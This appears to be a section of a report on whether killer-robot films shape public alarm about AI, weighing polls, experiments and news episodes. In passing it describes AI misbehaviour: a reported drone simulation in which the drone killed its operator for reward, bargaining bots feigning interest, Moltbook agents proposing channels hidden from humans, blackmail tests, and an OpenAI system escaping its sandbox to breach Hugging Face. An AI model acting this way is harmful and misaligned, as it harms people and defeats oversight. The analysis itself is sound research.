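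Carpenter and her colleague Kevin Young then ran a larger test of the films themselves, which they published in 2018 and summarised for the politics site Good Authority. They gave a representative sample of 1,000 Americans a list of popular films and series, including several about killer robots, and asked which they had seen. Half answered before giving their opinion of autonomous weapons, so that they had the films in mind, and half answered afterwards. As in 2013, calling the weapons "killer robots" had no significant effect on people's opinions. Asking about the films first also had no significant effect.

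People who had seen a lot of science fiction opposed the weapons more. Being asked about the films before the weapons strengthened opposition, but only among the most devoted fans. This fits script theory fairly well, because someone who ticks twenty titles on a list has far more to remember than someone who ticks two. But researchers who look for effects in subgroups find some by chance, and the summary does not report how large this one was.

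Young and Carpenter also asked people to explain their opinions. Few mentioned science fiction, and most gave moral or practical objections to letting a machine decide whom to kill. openDemocracy's *How scared are people of killer robots and why does it matter* reported a similar survey in which opposition was most concentrated among well-informed people, the highly educated and members of the armed forces. Soldiers have better reasons to worry about weapons that pick their own targets than what they have seen in films.

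*Beyond Robopocalypticism* (Carpenter, 2013) had already suggested that worry might lead people to the stories, rather than the reverse. Killer robots in American fiction are sometimes loyal or even heroic, so Carpenter asked why people discussing real weapons kept returning to stories of a robot uprising. She answered that they were already uneasy about machines that kill and chose the story that suited their unease. If she is right, the frequent references to *The Terminator* result from public concern and are poor evidence that the film caused it.

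### Ninety minutes with a helpful robot

A film holds an audience for an hour and a half, far longer than it takes to read a label or look at a picture. In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues randomly assigned students to watch one of two films. Twenty-nine watched *Robot and Frank* (2012), in which an ageing jewel thief with mild dementia befriends the robot that looks after him. The other 27 watched *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2012), about a man who says he is building a time machine. The students answered questions about robots that care for old people after the film, and again online about two weeks later.

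Students who had watched the robot film had a much clearer idea of what such a robot might do, scoring one point higher on a five-point scale. The gap was almost as large two weeks later. But they were not significantly more willing to use one. The difference was 0.16 points on the day and 0.12 points two weeks later. With so few students, the true effect on the day could plausibly have been anything from a fall of 0.3 points to a rise of 0.65 points.

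Appel and colleagues put more weight on an indirect effect. The film gave students a clearer idea of the robot, students with a clearer idea felt that such robots suited their values, and those students were more willing to use one. They estimate that this path raised willingness by 0.30 points. However, the study randomly assigned only the film each student watched, not how clear the student's ideas were or how well robots suited the student's values. The scales for values and willingness also overlap, since someone who finds care robots in line with their principles will naturally say they might use one. The researchers add that a clearer idea of a robot may put some people off, which would explain why the film had so little effect overall.

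The experiment therefore gives good evidence that a film can shape what people imagine, but much weaker evidence that it changes what they want. The students in Budapest likewise imagined disasters from films without expecting them to happen.

*Robot and Frank* is also about a helpful robot, nearly the opposite of the rogue-machine story, so its effect on viewers doesn't show what effect *The Terminator* has. The researchers acknowledge that a film in which the robot turned on Frank might have made students less willing to have one. The result does show that fiction can make a strange machine seem less strange, as Moscovici's theory would predict. In an earlier experiment that the paper describes, people who read a short story about a robot found the robot less eerie than people who read a leaflet about it.

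Audiences also seem to keep fantasy somewhat apart from the real world. The paper cites research in which readers used information from stories to answer general-knowledge questions, even when it was wrong, but did so less often when the story was set in a fantastic world than in an ordinary one.

### Why finding no effect settles little

All of these results are compatible with the view that alarm depends on the films, because one more picture of *The Terminator* will add very little if everyone already has the film in mind.

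Suppose that a share k of the audience already thinks of the story whenever AI comes up, and that a reminder changes opinion by d points among everyone else. The average effect that an experiment can detect is then

effect = (1 − k) × d

In a 2016 CBS News survey, 19 per cent of Americans had seen none of the films. If they were the only people who did not know the story, k, the share who knew it, would be 0.81. Even if a reminder then moved each of the 19 per cent by half a point, the average would move by just under 0.1 points. In the 2020 experiment, about 500 people saw each picture, so a difference of less than about 0.11 points between groups could be chance. The researchers could therefore have missed a considerable effect on people who did not know the story. The true value of k is probably higher than 0.81, because many people know what Skynet is without having seen the films, which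 would make the effect even harder to find.

The killer-robot survey does not fit this defence well. If knowing the films made further reminders useless, devoted fans should have reacted least to being asked about them, but only they reacted. A defender could say that most people know the story without having it in mind, and that a list of titles brings it back only for fans. But then most people gave their opinion of autonomous weapons without thinking of the story, and a majority of them still opposed the weapons.

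Researchers lack a group of people who have never encountered the rogue-machine story. Pollsters can find people who have missed a particular film. Morning Consult (2023), for example, asked 2,201 American adults for their opinions of films such as *M3GAN* and *Ex Machina*. But someone who has never heard of *Ex Machina* may have learned the same plot from a cartoon, a joke or a newspaper headline. Surveying people in other countries does not solve the problem either. More than a quarter of the Indian respondents in the four-country survey named popular Indian works, mostly films such as the Tamil-language *Enthiran* (2010), in which a robot turns on its maker.

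Without a group of people who have never encountered the story, surveys can only compare people who know it well with people who know it a little. So far, these comparisons have mostly found that more exposure does not bring more concern, which counts against the claim that each new film or picture noticeably raises alarm. But they can't test whether some exposure is necessary, so they do not refute the claim that alarm depends on a story that everyone learned long ago.

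An experiment might also find no effect because people already have settled views. *The As-If Machine* (2026), an experiment on distant risks unrelated to films, used AI to simulate for each participant how a risk might affect them. The simulation made two risks feel closer, but compared with an ordinary description, it moved attitudes to protecting satellites from hackers by 0.54 standard deviations and attitudes to science funding by only 0.16. The paper suggests that people had more settled views on science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage in the previous two years.

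If this explanation is right, the same film image could have affected people's views of AI more before 2020 than it would now, when AI is in the news every day. The surveys of 2013 to 2022 would then describe an earlier period, both in what people thought of AI, before most of them had talked to a chatbot, and in how easily their opinions changed.

Recent experiments have mostly varied the description of the machine rather than using the films, as Hou and colleagues did with humanlike language. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) used short accounts of the working day of an invented AI called Corion. One experiment described it as autonomous, and another, with 276 American adults, described it as sentient. Participants then rated, among other things, how cautious people should be about AI. The same method could test which elements of the rogue-machine story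 worry people, for instance by adding a refusal to one version and an escape to another. Participants' knowledge of the films could still affect their answers.

### Two presidents and a campaign

Officials are easier to study than the public in one respect, because we can sometimes compare the date they saw a film with the date of a decision. Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames* at Camp David in June 1983, the weekend it opened. According to the journalist Fred Kaplan's reconstruction, Reagan described the plot to a meeting of advisers and members of Congress a few days later and asked General John Vessey, the top US military officer, whether someone could really break into the military's computers. A week later Vessey reported that the problem was much worse than the president thought. In September 1984 Reagan signed a directive on the security of government computers and communications.

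Here a film does seem to have affected a decision, or at least its timing. The film prompted Reagan's question, which led Vessey to investigate. But specialists had been warning about the problem since the 1960s, and one of them, Willis Ware, had advised the film's writers. The government might have issued a similar directive later without the film.

Reagan's directive dealt with people who break into computers, as the film's teenager does. It had almost nothing to do with machines that escape human control, so it is weak evidence that the rogue-machine story influences people.

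The film Joe Biden watched was much closer to that story. In *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* (2023), a program called the Entity escapes its makers, kills a submarine's crew and resists every attempt to control it, so the film has all five elements on the checklist. When Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, his deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that the president had watched the film at Camp David. Reed said that if Biden had not already been worried about AI, the film gave him plenty more to worry about.

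News stories emphasized this, but the dates suggest that the decision was already under way when Biden saw the film. The White House had called in the heads of AI companies in May, and on 21 July, nine days after the film opened in America, it announced that it was preparing an executive order. Biden had also seen fake images of himself and learned how little recorded speech a program needs to copy someone's voice. The order, which Donald Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies to share safety tests of their most powerful models with the government, but it also covered faked content, discrimination and jobs. The Entity may have made Biden keener to sign the order, but there is no sign that it changed what the order contained.

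Campaigners against autonomous weapons treated films mainly as a way to get attention. Carpenter's *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016) draws on interviews with leading figures in the campaign and on her observation of its events. She had earlier reported on Duck of Minerva that, judging from her conversations with campaigners, they had always meant the name "killer robots" more for the media than to frighten the public. Human Rights Watch had used the phrase in the title of its 2012 report on the weapons. When a remake of *RoboCop* came out in February 2014, the campaign wrote on its website that the film hit "the right messages". The campaign had already been calling for a ban for almost a year, so the remake publicized an existing demand.

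The campaigners had probably known older killer-robot films for most of their lives, and we cannot tell whether they would have taken up the cause without those films. But the name they chose seems to have influenced journalists, who illustrated articles about a possible treaty with pictures of the Terminator.

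## Whether events that resemble the films raise concern more than larger advances do

Three times between 2017 and early 2026, the press reported stories that sounded like the opening of a film about rebellious machines, although the AI involved could do little that was new. If resemblance to these films alarms people more than technical advances do, these stories should have worried them more than AlphaFold or the proof about fluid flow that OpenAI published in September 2026.

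### Bargaining bots, a drone and a social network

In June 2017 researchers at Facebook described two programs that learned to bargain over books, hats and balls. The programs first copied human negotiators and then practised with each other, earning points for a good deal but none for writing proper English. Their messages soon turned into strings such as "balls have zero to me to me to me". The researchers wanted programs that could bargain with people, so they changed the training to keep the messages in English.

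By late July, headlines in several countries announced that Facebook had shut down an AI after it invented its own language, and some added that the engineers had panicked. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, replied that programs often drift into such shorthand, and that changing the settings of an experiment is not the same as shutting down an AI. The team had also found that the bots had learned to feign interest in an item so that they could give it up later as a concession. That behavior was more like HAL's, but the July headlines were mostly about the language.

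Press accounts of the episode had three elements of the rogue-machine story: an identifiable machine, an apparent will of its own, and disobedience. Nobody's life depended on the bots, and according to the headlines, the engineers stopped them at once.

The second story was about a hypothetical drone. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who led AI testing for the US Air Force, told a conference in London about a simulation in which a drone earned points for destroying missile sites, but a human operator could forbid each strike. The drone killed the operator because the operator's vetoes kept it from earning points. When its trainers penalised it for the killing, it destroyed the tower the operator used to communicate with it. Newspapers around the world repeated the account at the start of June. The Air Force then denied running any such simulation, and Hamilton said he had misspoken and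 meant a thought experiment, though he still thought the outcome plausible. As first reported, the drone showed all five elements, like HAL and Skynet.

Moltbook opened in late January 2026 as a discussion site where AI agents posted and people could read along. The agents wrote about whether they were conscious, founded a mock religion with a lobster theme, and suggested talking somewhere humans could not read their messages. Screenshots spread quickly, and some well-known technologists compared the site to science fiction. The security company Wiz then found that the site's 1.5 million registered agents belonged to about 17,000 people, and that a person could easily post while posing as an agent. The agents ran on models that anyone could already use. Moltbook scores three if the whole site counts as one machine, and two otherwise.

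Any lasting effect of these news stories on opinion is hard to find. Few pollsters in 2017 asked about AI regularly enough to detect a change. Hamilton's remarks became news in the same week that hundreds of scientists and executives signed their warning about extinction, so a poll from that summer cannot separate the effects of the two.

Moltbook's effect on public concern is easier to check. Two months after the site opened, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 Americans about AI, and 46 per cent expected AI's effects on society to be negative, compared with 47 per cent the previous June. In February and March 2026, YouGov also found 41 per cent concerned that some technology would end the human race, about the same as the 43 per cent who had said this of AI in June 2025. Quinnipiac University recorded a large rise between April 2025 and March 2026 in the share of Americans who expected AI to do more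 harm than good in their daily lives. But YouGov (2025) found that pessimism about AI's effect on society rose from 41 to 47 per cent between April and June 2025, so much of Quinnipiac's rise may have come before Moltbook existed.

These polls could have missed a fright that lasted only a week or two. The corrections also came quickly, and anyone who read them had less reason to stay worried.

### "Skynet Day"

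The breach of Hugging Face was different because it really happened. In July 2026 an OpenAI system escaped the closed environment where the company was testing it, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI called it the first incident of its kind. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, told colleagues to remember it as "the first true AI safety incident". The Associated Press article *For some, so-called 'Skynet Day' came too close to sci-fi* (Kellman and Bahr, 2026) described "Skynet Day" as the new shorthand for 22 July.

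The breach had four of the five elements, lacking only power over human lives. People could name the maker and blame its system, the system seemed to act on its own initiative, it left the environment its makers had set for it, and nobody stopped it before it got into another company's computers.

Kellman and Bahr compared the breach to Skynet and to the scene in which HAL reads the astronauts' lips. They also mentioned the alien queen in *Aliens*, who works out how to use a lift, and the velociraptors in *Jurassic Park*, which learn to open a door. In these last two scenes a dangerous animal, not a machine, turns out to be cleverer than people thought, and that idea could frighten a reader who had never heard of Skynet. Bahr had also co-written the Associated Press film guide that put *The Terminator* first, so films were a natural comparison for her, whether or not her readers were thinking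 of them.

People also use the name Skynet for machines that have not rebelled. The Israeli military has a program called Lavender that ranks people from 0 to 100 by how likely they are to be militants, an intelligence officer told the Associated Press. The military says its analysts examine targets independently, together with senior officers. A Reddit user joked that Skynet had arrived and had a pleasant name. Lavender has a name and some power over human lives, but it does what its users ask, so it scores only two. A deadly purpose is apparently enough to make people think of Skynet. Counting press mentions of Skynet is therefore a poor way to measure how well an event fits the story.

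The breach had a real victim and, if specialists such as Graham were right about its importance, was also a large advance in capability. People who became more worried afterwards could have been reacting to its resemblance to the films, to the new ability or to the harm.

### Concern before the breach

Many people were already worried. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports answers to a question Pew has asked every year since 2021 about how the growing use of AI in daily life makes people feel.

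| Year | More concerned than excited, all adults | More concerned than excited, under 30 | More excited than concerned, all adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 31% | 18% |
| 2022 | 38% | 29% | 15% |
| 2023 | 52% | 42% | 10% |
| 2024 | 51% | 39% | 11% |
| 2025 | 50% | 47% | 10% |
| 2026 | 52% | 55% | 9% |

Pew ran the 2026 survey from 22 to 28 June, more than three weeks before the breach, so the 52 per cent cannot be a reaction to Skynet Day.

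Nearly all of the increase in concern among adults overall came between Pew's 2022 and 2023 surveys, when ChatGPT reached many millions of users. In ordinary use, ChatGPT has one element of the rogue-machine story, a name, or two if its refusals count, though it refuses mostly because OpenAI trained it to. The largest jump in Pew's series therefore followed an advance that did not fit the story well. But the same months also brought Sydney's declarations to Kevin Roose, which fitted the story better, and the first widely read warnings about human extinction from AI.

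Among adults under 30, concern rose by 16 points between 2024 and June 2026. Over the same period, the share who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61 to 73 per cent, which may explain part of the change. An escaped AI could not have caused it, because the breach had not happened yet. The 2025 blackmail tests and Moltbook fell within those two years, but it is hard to see why they would have worried young adults so much more than everyone else.

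Gallup's annual question produced different results over the same years. *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40 per cent in 2023 to 31 per cent in 2025, then rose to 39 per cent in 2026. About half of respondents choose another option, that AI does equal amounts of harm and good. The article gives no interview dates, so we cannot tell whether the 2026 rise came before or after the breach.

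YouGov's question about extinction is closer to the films. YouGov asks people how concerned they are that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". In April 2023, 46 per cent were very or somewhat concerned. The figure was 43 per cent that November, in YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), and 37 per cent by March 2025, although AI had improved enormously in the meantime. By June 2025 it was back at 43 per cent.

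Fear of extinction rose by 6 points between March and June 2025, and Anthropic reported its blackmail tests in May. The June poll had a margin of error of about 4 points. If the March poll had the same margin, the margin for the difference between them is √(4² + 4²), or about 5.7 points, so the rise is only just larger than chance would easily produce. Worries unrelated to rebellious machines rose by almost as much. Over the same period, the share of Americans who were very concerned about misleading deepfakes went from 58 to 63 per cent, and the shares very concerned about dependence on technology, lost creativity and less face-to-face contact each rose by 5 points. People seem to have become more pessimistic about AI in general that spring. If the blackmail story had been the main cause, we would expect fear of extinction to have risen much more than the other worries.

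YouGov's April 2023 poll also asked about eight other ways in which humanity might end. Two-thirds of Americans were concerned about nuclear weapons and the same share about a world war, 53 per cent about a pandemic and 52 per cent about climate change. AI came fifth. Asteroids, the subject of two blockbusters in 1998, worried 37 per cent. An alien invasion came last at 25 per cent, although Hollywood has made at least as many films about alien invasions as about robot revolts. People evidently have to think a familiar story could happen before it worries them, and by 2023 they could see AI working on their own phones and computers.

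In the same poll, 63 per cent of those who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about extinction, compared with 37 per cent of those who never used them. This is evidence against the idea that people who know chatbots only from the news would be the most alarmed. Age may account for some of the difference, because adults under 30 were twice as likely to be concerned as those over 65 and probably used the tools more. In June 2025, 51 per cent of weekly users expected AI's effect on society to be positive and 27 per cent expected it to be negative. But that was a different question, and people can expect AI to be useful and still fear where it leads.

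All these figures measure agreement. Seven weeks before the breach, Lakshya Jain, the political data director of the magazine The Argument, compared agreement with priority in a poll of 3,008 registered voters. Jain (2026) reported in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27 per cent thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6 per cent of all voters named AI as one of their two top issues. Twenty-five per cent thought extinction likely but did not name AI, which means that more than nine in ten of those who expected extinction put at least two other issues ahead of AI.

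It is too strong to say these voters "don't care". Someone who can name only two issues may choose prices and health care because those hurt now, while their answer about extinction may cover the next thousand years. Jain thinks a danger stays theoretical for voters until they see it in their own lives. He points out that they opposed banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering or manufacturing, where AI is already most present. His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried that only a crisis would make AI a priority. The breach was a crisis for Hugging Face, but probably few voters noticed any effect on their own lives.

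British polling from 2023 also suggests that everyday concerns come first. According to YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic*, when AI came up, 50 per cent of Britons thought first of its effects on everyday life, such as jobs and society, and 18 per cent of the risk to humanity's survival.

### September 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, almost seven weeks after the breach, and posted his warnings. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof the same day. In the following weeks, leaders of companies that build the most advanced models called for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up, and President Trump resisted. Almost all the polls cited as evidence of alarm after Skynet Day come from this period.

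In the middle of the month, news outlets reported that most Americans thought AI could destroy humanity. Common Dreams published *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026), and The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds saw a moderate risk, "in the wake of warnings from industry figures". Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, credited a similar finding to a Politico poll, and all three articles are probably about that poll. "Terrified" greatly overstates the finding, because people can see a moderate risk without being terrified, as many Californians do with earthquakes.

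In a September poll, CBS News found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. Most wanted to slow AI down rather than stop it.

The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC questioned 2,140 adults on 24–28 September. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report that 64 per cent considered the pace of AI development too fast, 27 per cent about right and 8 per cent too slow. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Respondents could call both important, so their answers do not show which they would put first.

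One respondent, Ron Theusch, a truck driver from rural Minnesota, knew *The Terminator* well and brought it up himself. He described it as the film "where the robots came back and killed everybody" and said that people relate to it. But his main concern was something that isn't in the film, losing his job. He could easily picture that too, as a stream of self-driving trucks running up and down Interstate 35 day and night.

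The highest figure came from Quinnipiac University on 30 September, when 73 per cent of Americans were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival (38 per cent very concerned and 35 per cent somewhat concerned). Quinnipiac gave no earlier figure for comparison. It did give one for harm in daily life. The share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their own lives was 53 per cent, compared with 55 per cent in March, even though a machine had by then broken out of a laboratory and into another company.

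The two results are compatible. The breach may have made people more afraid for humanity without changing what they expected from AI at work or at school. Or concern about humanity's survival may have been almost as high before the breach, since 80 per cent of respondents to the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) in March were very or somewhat concerned about AI in general.

Quinnipiac also asked which worried respondents more, autonomous AI agents that harm humanity or people who use AI to harm it. Even after two months of news about an autonomous AI, 52 per cent chose people and 33 per cent chose the agents. A third of the public is still a large group, and many of those who chose people probably worry about both.

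The polls of 2026 also asked very different things.

| Poll | Interviews | What people agreed with | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain | 29 May–3 June | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| Pew Research Center | 22–28 June | AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited | 52% |
| Ortutay and Sanders | 24–28 September | AI is developing too fast | 64% |
| Quinnipiac University | Published 30 September | They are concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

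The near-tripling in the last column over four months doesn't show that alarm almost tripled, because Jain's voters said how likely extinction was, while Quinnipiac's respondents said whether the possibility concerned them. People who say they are concerned may think extinction is probable, or only that it would be terrible. YouGov's *Do you think the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human* (2026), a question put to Britons on 10 September, avoids some of this ambiguity by asking whether the end of all human life is a "realistic or unrealistic prospect".

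Smaller changes to a poll seem to matter less. In its first extinction poll of April 2023, YouGov asked about a pause in AI development, and mentioned fears of "profound risks", before asking about extinction. In its second poll that month, it asked about extinction before the pause, listed AI with other threats, and let people answer that extinction by AI was impossible. The result was 46 per cent in both polls.

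### Seven weeks without a poll

A pollster would have needed to repeat an old question in August to separate the effect of the breach from that of the September warnings. None of the main polls on extinction or general concern did so. The closest is Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026), a survey of 5,154 adults that ran from 5 July to 1 August and was under way when the breach became news. Comparing the people who answered in the first half of July with those who answered in the last week would be close to an experiment, provided the two groups were otherwise alike.

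Without such a comparison, the warnings explain the September figures at least as well as the breach does. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* linked its results to a series of warnings that same week, not to anything a machine had done in July. An insider's resignation is the act of a human rather than a rogue machine, and it is frightening because someone who knows the technology gave up a job over it.

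But the warnings were about machines that might escape human control, and the breach had made such warnings easier to believe. Coxon's posts might have found far fewer readers in a year without Skynet Day. If so, the breach contributed to the alarm in September by bringing more readers to an insider's testimony, and not only by reminding people of a film plot.

Quinnipiac found that 74 per cent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, yet the public's views in September were much like the warnings some of those leaders were giving. People may believe a company more readily when it speaks against its own interest. Or they may have reached the same conclusion because they distrust the companies and doubt that their leaders can keep a dangerous machine under control.

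### Liberals and conservatives

If films explained the rise in fear of extinction, it should have happened among people of all political views, since nearly everyone in America knows *The Terminator*. It did not. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42 per cent of liberals and 45 per cent of conservatives were concerned in 2023. By September 2026 the figures were 61 and 44 per cent. The difference between the two changes is

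(61 − 42) − (44 − 45) = 20 points

A cause that affected both groups equally would have produced a difference of about zero. If liberals watch more science fiction than conservatives, that would explain a steady gap, but not one that opened within three years. The breach alone cannot explain the difference either, because conservatives also read about it.

Politics probably explains why Democrats are more worried about AI than Republicans. The president dismissed the concerns as a hoax and opposed a slowdown, which gave his supporters a reason to be calm and his opponents a reason to worry. In the Associated Press poll, 67 per cent of adults disapproved of his handling of AI, and about three-quarters of Democrats thought AI was developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans. YouGov found in mid-September that 53 per cent of Democrats, 45 per cent of independents and 29 per cent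 of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious. Some of this division existed before the breach. Early in 2026, 46 per cent of Democrats were concerned that a technology would end the human race, compared with 37 per cent of Republicans.

The result does not rule out a role for the story. Liberals and conservatives may both have thought of Skynet in July, and liberals may have taken the idea more seriously because they trusted neither the companies nor the government to deal with the danger. In that case the story would matter only to people who already had a reason to believe it, a condition that the strong view does not allow.

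### The four combinations

The table scores each case on how large the advance was and how closely the event resembled the films. The scores are based on the first press reports, because those are what most people saw.

| Combination | Cases | What happened to concern |
|---|---|---|
| Leap and fit | Sydney; the Hugging Face breach | Many comparisons with films. After the breach, 73% were concerned for human survival, with no earlier figure to compare. Expected harm in daily life did not rise. |
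| Leap without fit | Deep Blue; AlphaGo; AlphaFold; image generators; Cicero; ChatGPT in ordinary use; the Navier–Stokes proof | Lawsuits over image generators, some fear in South Korea, and a jump of 14 points in Pew's series in the year that ChatGPT spread. Little or nothing after the others. |
| Fit without leap | Facebook's bots; the drone story; the blackmail tests; Moltbook | Many headlines. No visible rise after Moltbook. A small rise around the time of the blackmail tests, which everyday worries shared. |
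| Neither | Job cuts made with existing software; data centres; faked videos | More people expected job losses, and most opposed a data centre in their own community. |

People can be concerned about AI without a story like HAL or Skynet. The rise in the share of Americans who expect AI to destroy jobs is enough to show this, because that fear doesn't involve a machine that disobeys. The lawsuits artists brought over image generators didn't involve one either. The jump in concern that Pew found in 2023 also suggests this, but it is weaker evidence because Sydney and the first extinction warnings came in the same months as ChatGPT, which makes their effects hard to separate. Counting the replaced worker or the stolen picture as familiar stories too would only change the claim, which would no longer be about stories like HAL and Skynet.

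Resembling the films also doesn't seem to be enough to raise concern. Moltbook showed people talking machines that seemed to want privacy from humans, but two months later Americans were no more pessimistic about AI than they had been the previous summer. This case is less decisive than the one about jobs, because Moltbook scored three only on a generous count, the corrections came quickly, and polls could have missed a brief rise in alarm. The breach is a better counterexample if concern means expecting harm in one's own life. It scored four, nobody had to retract the reports of it, and that measure of concern did not change. Someone who thinks the resemblance is enough could fairly answer that the rogue-machine story would make people fear for humanity rather than for their own daily lives.

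It is harder to tell whether resemblance to the films makes concern more likely, other things being equal. In the press, the breach drew far more talk of rebellious machines than the Navier–Stokes proof did, although the proof was one of the year's largest advances. Polls cannot separate the two events' effects on public opinion, because the proof appeared on the day Coxon resigned and every September poll came after all three events. The breach also had a victim, unlike the proof. A fairer comparison would be with another system that broke into a company and did as much damage, but on its makers' orders.
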